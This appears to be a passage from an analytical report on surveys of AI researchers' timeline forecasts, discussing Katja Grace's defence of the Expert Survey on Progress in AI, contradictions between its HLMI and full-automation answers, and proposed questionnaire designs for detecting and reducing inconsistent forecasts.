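Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered common criticisms of it in October 2025. She concedes that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable" but gives two reasons for collecting them anyway.

Rough guesses can disprove a confident claim. The survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about it threatening humanity's existence, though others have often said that none do. Grace makes this argument about risk, but it also applies to timelines. The survey would disprove a claim that no AI researcher expects human-level AI this century, even if every date in it were unreliable.

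Grace's other reason is that governments have to guess anyway, because a decision to regulate a technology or speed it up depends on assumptions about its benefits and harms. She would prefer trustworthy quantitative models where they exist. Where they don't, she thinks guesses from many relatively well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She treats the forecasts as rough estimates and recommends more analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers.

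Explicit models of AI timelines aren't obviously a better alternative. Grace and colleagues list the models' median dates, which range from 2052 to after 3000. Each model may be internally consistent, but the choice between models affects the date even more than the choice between HLMI and FAOL.

Grace also replies to the charge that respondents who give a 5% chance of human extinction mean something far smaller. The charge rests mainly on the study in which the public's estimates fell enormously when people gave odds after seeing examples of rare events. She argues that someone who has 0.0001% in mind, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would type 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant tiny probabilities too. She knows of only one study that found the effect, and even if others replicate it, the lower answers might not be more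 reliable.

These arguments work well against the idea that respondents round up a tiny number, but less well if 5% just means "unlikely, but worth worrying about", because then respondents have no exact number in mind to round.

Grace adds that if the usual answers were far too high, people who have thought more about the subject would give lower ones, but their answers are similar or somewhat higher. On the questions directly about extinction, the median was 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less. In one table in the paper, 71% of people who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI more than a 10% chance, but another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more. If both tables describe the same group, they can't both be right, because a median of 5% means that at least half the group answered 5% or less.

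### The case against using the numbers in calculations

Critics object that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI. Their case is strongest when someone uses a forecast to make a decision. Suppose a government is considering a $1 billion programme that would bring $5 billion in benefits if machines can do all human work within 20 years, and nothing otherwise. The expected benefit is about $1.7 billion using the average forecast for HLMI, but $0.6 billion, less than the programme's cost, using the average forecast for FAOL. Whether the programme looks worthwhile would therefore depend on whether the survey designers asked about "tasks" or "occupations", and an official who saw only the final figure wouldn't know that.

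Surveying more researchers wouldn't solve this problem, and a more sophisticated calculation would only make the result look more rigorous than the answers it is based on.

Even if respondents made up their answers on the spot, the average can still be informative if they had relevant experience. In 1907, Francis Galton analysed 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a country fair. Probably nobody had an opinion about that ox before seeing it, but the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true figure was 1,198. The visitors had seen other oxen, however, and some knew what such animals weighed, whereas no AI researcher has seen human-level AI arrive. Researchers' experience should help more with the next few years of AI than with 2047 or 2116, although they have predicted that even some tasks AI had already done were years away.

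Grace is right that decisions about AI involve guesses, but those decisions don't always require a single number. A government can check how different policies would do if human-level AI arrived in 10 years, in 30 years or not this century, then choose one that does reasonably well in each case.

### Uses that survive incoherence

Surveys can still show whether opinion is moving. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for both HLMI and FAOL moved earlier, so researchers had clearly come to expect faster progress, whichever question better captures human-level AI. But between 2016 and 2022, the two dates moved in opposite directions, so a shift is convincing only if it appears under every wording. Even then, the new forecasts may be no better than the old ones.

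Researchers' answers to a single question are also spread out, which suggests that they don't share a settled view of when HLMI will arrive. Some of the spread must come from guessing, though, so it probably exaggerates how much they disagree.

The survey also rules out some claims of near-certainty. In 2023, at least 85% of respondents in the fixed-years framing gave HLMI a 4% chance or more within 20 years, so it would be wrong to say that AI researchers are almost sure machines won't outperform people at every task by 2043. At least half of those asked about FAOL gave it 2% or less over the same period, so it is close to true that a typical researcher nearly rules out FAOL by then, though this is false for HLMI. Some researchers take such early dates seriously under either wording, since the average chance even for FAOL was 12%.

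A single date such as 2047 is not reliable enough to use in calculating, for example, when income-tax revenue will fall. Someone who has to use these forecasts should at least repeat the calculation with 2116. If the conclusion changes, it depends on how the survey asked the question.

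## Questionnaires that detect or reduce contradictions

Repeating a calculation with both 2047 and 2116 shows whether the survey's wording affects a decision, but not what researchers meant. A better questionnaire could show what they meant. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) splits its questions among respondents, which keeps it short enough that people finish it. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page. The survey also keeps each person in one framing, which AI Impacts says is meant "to reduce confusion". But both choices hide most contradictions between one person's answers.

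Much of the current survey design is worth keeping. The organisers ask test respondents to think aloud, which can expose a misreading before thousands of people make it. They repeat the same wording from round to round, so a change in the answers can't be due to a change in the wording. When early rounds showed that the framing affected people's answers, they kept all the framings instead of choosing one. Without those random variants, the contradictions would be much harder to see.

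AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire follows its questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) with optional boxes for comments on "your interpretation" of the question. Researchers could sort those comments by how people understood "task" without taking more of respondents' time, although people who write comments may not be typical.

### Asking the same people about tasks and occupations

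The most direct way to find out whether individuals contradict themselves is to ask some of them about both HLMI and FAOL. The order should be random, because the first question may influence the answer to the second. *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA*, a study of an artificial thymus, asked experts for estimates in two formats and lists as a limitation that the order was always the same. If the second set of answers differs, the cause could be the format or the practice that people got from the first.

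If the organisers ask the questions in random order, they can still make the usual comparison between groups by using only each person's first answer. This lets them continue the series of published dates.

However, asking both questions may distort the answers. Some respondents may assume that a survey wouldn't ask the same thing twice, and so look for a difference between "every task" and "all occupations" that they wouldn't otherwise have seen. Others may notice the connection and copy their first answer. Putting unrelated questions between the two would weaken both effects but not remove them.

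A questionnaire could also ask whether one milestone includes the other: "If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, would it follow that every occupation could be automated?" A respondent who says yes but still puts FAOL decades after HLMI has contradicted herself, while one who says no may just be interpreting "task" narrowly. This question should come after the dates, because it reveals the connection between them. But people who have given conflicting dates might then say no to justify them, so it would help to also ask a separate random group that gives no dates.

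The examples people see may also shape what they think "every task" means. If so, people who get four easy tasks should expect HLMI sooner than people who get four hard ones. The public 2023 responses could be used to test this, since software chose each person's tasks at random, but only if people saw the tasks before they forecast HLMI. In the 2022 questionnaire, HLMI is in the first of seven parts and the tasks are in the fifth. If the 2023 survey used the same order, testing this would require a new survey that shows the tasks first.

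About 400 people would be enough for such a test, with 200 seeing easy tasks and 200 seeing hard ones. If answers about the chance of HLMI within 20 years have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a plausible figure for answers this varied, the difference between the two groups' averages would be accurate to within about 6 points. The gap between HLMI and FAOL on the same measure was 22 points in 2023, so the test could detect an effect about a third as large.

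### Conditions, time periods and missing answers

Adding the HLMI question's condition about major disruptions to the FAOL question would remove one possible reason for the gap. It would also make the new FAOL dates slightly harder to compare with the old ones, so the organisers could add it for only a random half of the FAOL group. If the two halves give similar answers, the condition probably doesn't contribute to the gap. A separate question about the chance of a major disruption within 20 years would show how much forecasts that assume no major disruption might differ from forecasts that don't.

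The same approach works for the longest period in the fixed-years framing. Half the HLMI group could still be asked about 40 years and the other half about 50, the period used for FAOL. If the average answers for the two periods are nearly equal, people are probably ignoring the length of the last period.

The lack of an "already done" answer is a bigger problem, since it can turn a correct answer into a forecast that lies years ahead. A box to tick would help people who are certain, but not someone who thinks AI has probably done the task. It would be better to ask for the chance that the task is feasible today. For milestones that may never happen, the survey could also ask for the chance that they ever will. If a is the chance that the milestone has already been reached and b the chance that it ever will be, the organisers could fit

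F(t) = a + (b − a) × G(t),

where G(t) is the usual gamma curve, which rises from 0 to 1. For someone who is 60% sure that AI can already win at poker, the curve starts at 60% instead of zero. For someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI will never arrive, it levels off at 80% instead of climbing to certainty.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) already asks for something close to b. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether artificial general intelligence will come before 2100 and, if so, when. This two-part question lets sceptics answer, but readers can easily mistake the year, which assumes arrival before 2100, for an overall forecast.

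Asking for both *a* and *b* every time would raise the number of answers per milestone from three to five. A shorter questionnaire could ask for *a* only for narrow tasks, some of which AI may already do, and for *b* only for HLMI and FAOL.

### Showing people what their answers imply

The organisers fit a curve to each person's answers after the survey. Adamczewski explains that this takes several judgement calls. A survey website could instead draw the curve immediately and ask the respondent whether it looks right.

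Showing respondents the curve implied by their answers would be most useful in the fixed-years framing. Someone who gives full automation of labor (FAOL) only low chances might see that her curve reaches 50% only after more than a century. She might accept that date or say she doesn't expect FAOL at all.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar approach in ecology. Participants forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef. For each, they gave a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. Because participants chose different confidence levels, the researchers widened or narrowed every range to 80% confidence. They then showed participants the adjusted ranges and encouraged them to change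 any that didn't match their beliefs.

The same calculation applies to HLMI. Suppose someone's best guess is 20 years, and they are 50% confident that the answer is between 10 and 50 years. The method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/50, or 1.6. This gives an 80% range of 4 to 68 years, and the respondent can object if 4 years seems absurd.

Respondents may accept whatever curve the screen shows because it looks more scientific than their own rough guess. The organisers would therefore need to keep the original answers, and to show curves to only some respondents to measure the effect.

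### Prompts to reconsider

All these changes help detect contradictions or find where they come from. Reducing contradictions is a separate aim, and giving people a chance to reconsider their answers does little by itself to achieve it.

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged how likely a decision-maker was to act. They then estimated how likely she thought she was to succeed, and the lowest chance of success at which she would act. If she believes her chance is 60% and would act at anything above 40%, she will presumably act. About 64% of participants made at least one first judgement that conflicted with their later estimates, and about 30% of all judgements were inconsistent.

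Participants could then review their first judgement, and 30% changed something. Revision made 12.8% of the inconsistent judgements consistent, but it also made 3.5% of the consistent ones inconsistent. Because more than twice as many judgements were consistent to begin with, the losses offset most of the gains. If both percentages apply to all judgements, the inconsistent share fell only from about 30% to 28%.

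A prompt can also point out the contradiction. A survey about AI's effects on the American economy, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, gave such prompts to economists, AI experts and superforecasters. Participants forecast economic growth and other outcomes under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and also gave an overall forecast. The overall forecast has to lie between the lowest and highest of the three scenario forecasts, because one of the scenarios is bound to happen. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios can't consistently expect 5% overall.

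The organisers emailed people whose answers broke this rule, or looked odd in some other way, and showed them those answers. They said nobody had to change a forecast they believed in, and offered $50 to people who spent substantial time on the review. Afterwards they dropped any forecasts that still broke the rule. Members of the public got no email, so the organisers just dropped their inconsistent forecasts.

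| Group | Received prompts | People in the growth results before and after | Share dropped | People in the labour force results before and after | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Yes | 69, then 64 | 7% | 69, then 60 | 13% |
| AI experts | Yes | 52, then 47 | 10% | 52, then 47 | 10% |
| Superforecasters | Yes | 38, then 35 | 8% | 38, then 34 | 11% |
| Public | No | 401, then 261 | 35% | 401, then 226 | 44% |

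The prompts probably helped, but the table can't show how much. The experts and superforecasters might have been more consistent than the public to begin with, and the organisers didn't have a randomly chosen control group that received no emails. The corrections made little difference to the results. For example, economists' median forecast of annual growth to 2030 under rapid AI progress went from 3.5% to 3.3%.

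A prompt about HLMI and FAOL would have to change the results much more, because the two forecasts are far apart. It could also produce agreement without better judgement, since someone who answered 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL could satisfy the prompt by entering 20 for both.

Recording which answer people change would be useful. If most moved HLMI later, they had probably overlooked the hardest jobs when they first thought about "every task". If most moved FAOL earlier, thinking about individual jobs may have made them too cautious. Neither result would prove that the new date was better, so some respondents should get no prompt, and the organisers should score both groups when the outcomes are known. That will take a long time for HLMI. FutureSearch, which tests AI models as forecasters, points out that anyone can check the consistency of a model's ten-year forecasts now but must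 wait ten years to grade them. The same is true of people's forecasts, so a fair test of prompts has to include milestones only a year or two away.

### Discussion, briefings and written reasons

More elaborate methods also give people information before they answer again. The reef forecasts followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants first answered alone. They then saw a graph of their own and their group's anonymous estimates, exchanged comments for ten days, and privately answered again. Of the 76 people who completed the first round, 58 stayed for the second, and 45 of those changed at least one estimate.

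Some of the changes corrected mistakes. One participant had entered 60 starfish per survey tow and, after looking at the data again, lowered this to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Another had thought that the reef was closer to a different town. The discussion also showed that two of the 14 questions were ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the reef data had checked the wording. People's answers to those two questions varied widely. Since trained reviewers can miss an ambiguity in a question about water temperature, it isn't surprising that the word "task" has caused trouble in surveys about AI.

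Hemming and colleagues found that group averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and that the second round improved the estimates further. But every group had a discussion, so the study can't show whether the discussion helped or whether people improved because they considered the question again. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* also reports that groups using the protocol accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. In both cases people could investigate the evidence, and the answer was known fairly soon. A group discussing HLMI has less evidence to investigate, and its members may just adopt the view of whoever argues best.

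Groups using the protocol don't have to agree, because the organisers combine the private estimates mathematically, as *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* explains. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Tony O'Hagan developed, experts also judge alone before they talk, but a facilitator then helps them agree on one curve that an impartial observer might reasonably hold after hearing the whole discussion. Software shows the experts what the curve implies while they can still object. This should catch many contradictions, but a single agreed curve would hide the wide disagreement among AI researchers, which is one of the more useful things ESPAI measures.

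Briefings are a cheaper way to add information. In a pilot study of forecasts about the cost and performance of new technologies, people who received briefings on policy, economics and social factors gave wider ranges than people who received no help. That is probably an improvement, because experts' ranges for future technologies are usually too narrow. But briefings might not bring forecasts for HLMI and FAOL closer together. A briefing about regulation and public acceptance could even encourage people to forecast adoption, which ESPAI respondents are instructed to ignore.

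The main extra evidence that LEAP collects is the written explanation panelists give for every forecast. Each monthly survey has only five or six forecasting questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the experts' explanations averaged 92 words. The organisers give prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy. They also provide past data and detailed rules for judging each outcome, so that panelists are less likely to interpret the same question differently.

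Explanations can reveal contradictions that the numbers alone would not. For example, a panelist might write that robots won't match a plumber this century but give FAOL a 60% chance by 2060. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) looks for similar mismatches in forecasting tournaments, such as a forecaster describing an event as unlikely and then giving it a high probability, and links them to lower accuracy. Explanations would also show whether people are thinking of surgeons, robots or labour laws when they estimate a date for FAOL.

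The median LEAP expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, almost three times as long as ESPAI takes, and receives about $167. Paying all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI at that rate would have cost roughly $460,000, compared with $140,000 at $50 each. LEAP also lost 23% of its experts between the first and second surveys, though only 4% between the second and third. It would be more practical for ESPAI to ask a random tenth of respondents for a few sentences about HLMI or FAOL.

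Detailed rules don't prevent every misreading. LEAP's question about what share of the panel would choose each scenario led to an error in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which the institute later corrected. The survey on the American economy used a clearer question, which asked for the probability that a scenario would be the one experts chose most often. The organisers can still score the answers with a vote.

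LEAP also asks the same people some questions more than once. In 2025 and again nine months later, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than that. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 points, which doesn't show these larger individual changes in both directions.

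The forecasts look fairly stable, but allowing a one-point difference is generous when the averages all lie between 7 and 9. Asking a small random group the same question again after two or three weeks, instead of nine months, would leave less time for real changes of mind.

### A six-question module

The cheapest of these ideas would fit into a short module for 400 people, about one in seven of those who took ESPAI in 2023:

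| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. The chance of HLMI within 20 years, if no major disruption holds science back | One half of the main comparison |
| 2. The chance that AI will reach a certain milestone by the end of next year | A forecast that can soon be scored |
| 3. The chance that it will reach a harder milestone, which entails the one in question 2, by the same date | A contradiction that can soon be scored |
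| 4. The chance of FAOL within 20 years, on the same condition as in question 1 | The other half of the main comparison |
| 5. Whether FAOL would follow from HLMI | Separates contradictions from different readings |
| 6. A page showing the person's earlier answers, which they can now change | Measures the effect of reconsidering |

The software would give a random half of the people questions 1 and 4 in the opposite order. The last page would show everyone their answers and, for a separately chosen random half, a sentence pointing out any that conflict. This would make four groups of about 100.

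The main result would be the share of people who gave HLMI a higher chance than FAOL before they reached the last page. Suppose 120 people did, which is 30%. The margin of error for a share p among n people is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n],

so with p at 0.3 and n at 400 it is about 4.5 percentage points. In 19 surveys out of 20, the true rate would be within that distance of the measured one, here between 25.5% and 34.5%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 people.

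The organisers could then repeat the calculation for people who said in question 5 that FAOL would follow. If 90 of 300 such people gave conflicting chances, the rate would again be 30%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The organisers should also report how many answers conflict by more than 5 percentage points, because answers of 31% and 30% barely contradict each other.

Comparing ESPAI's separate groups implies that at least about 35% of people would give conflicting answers if asked each question alone. If 20% of people gave conflicting answers in the module, that would suggest that seeing both questions makes some people more consistent, while a rate of 50% would suggest that many people contradict themselves even when they see both. A rate of 30% would be hard to interpret, because both figures have margins of error of several percentage points.

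Four hundred people are enough to measure the contradiction rate but too few to measure the effect of a prompt precisely. If 30% of the 200 people without a prompt still had conflicting answers at the end, compared with 20% of the 200 people with a prompt, the difference would be 10 points with a margin of error of about 8 points. A smaller effect could easily go undetected.

Testing whether the prompt improves accuracy takes the most data. If everyone forecast the same two milestones and AI reached both, a prompt that merely made people more optimistic would seem to have improved their judgement. The software should therefore draw questions 2 and 3 from a list of perhaps 20 pairs, so that the comparison doesn't depend on a single result. Each pair would then go to only about 20 people, so it would probably take several rounds to find out whether prompted respondents forecast more accurately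 or only more consistently.
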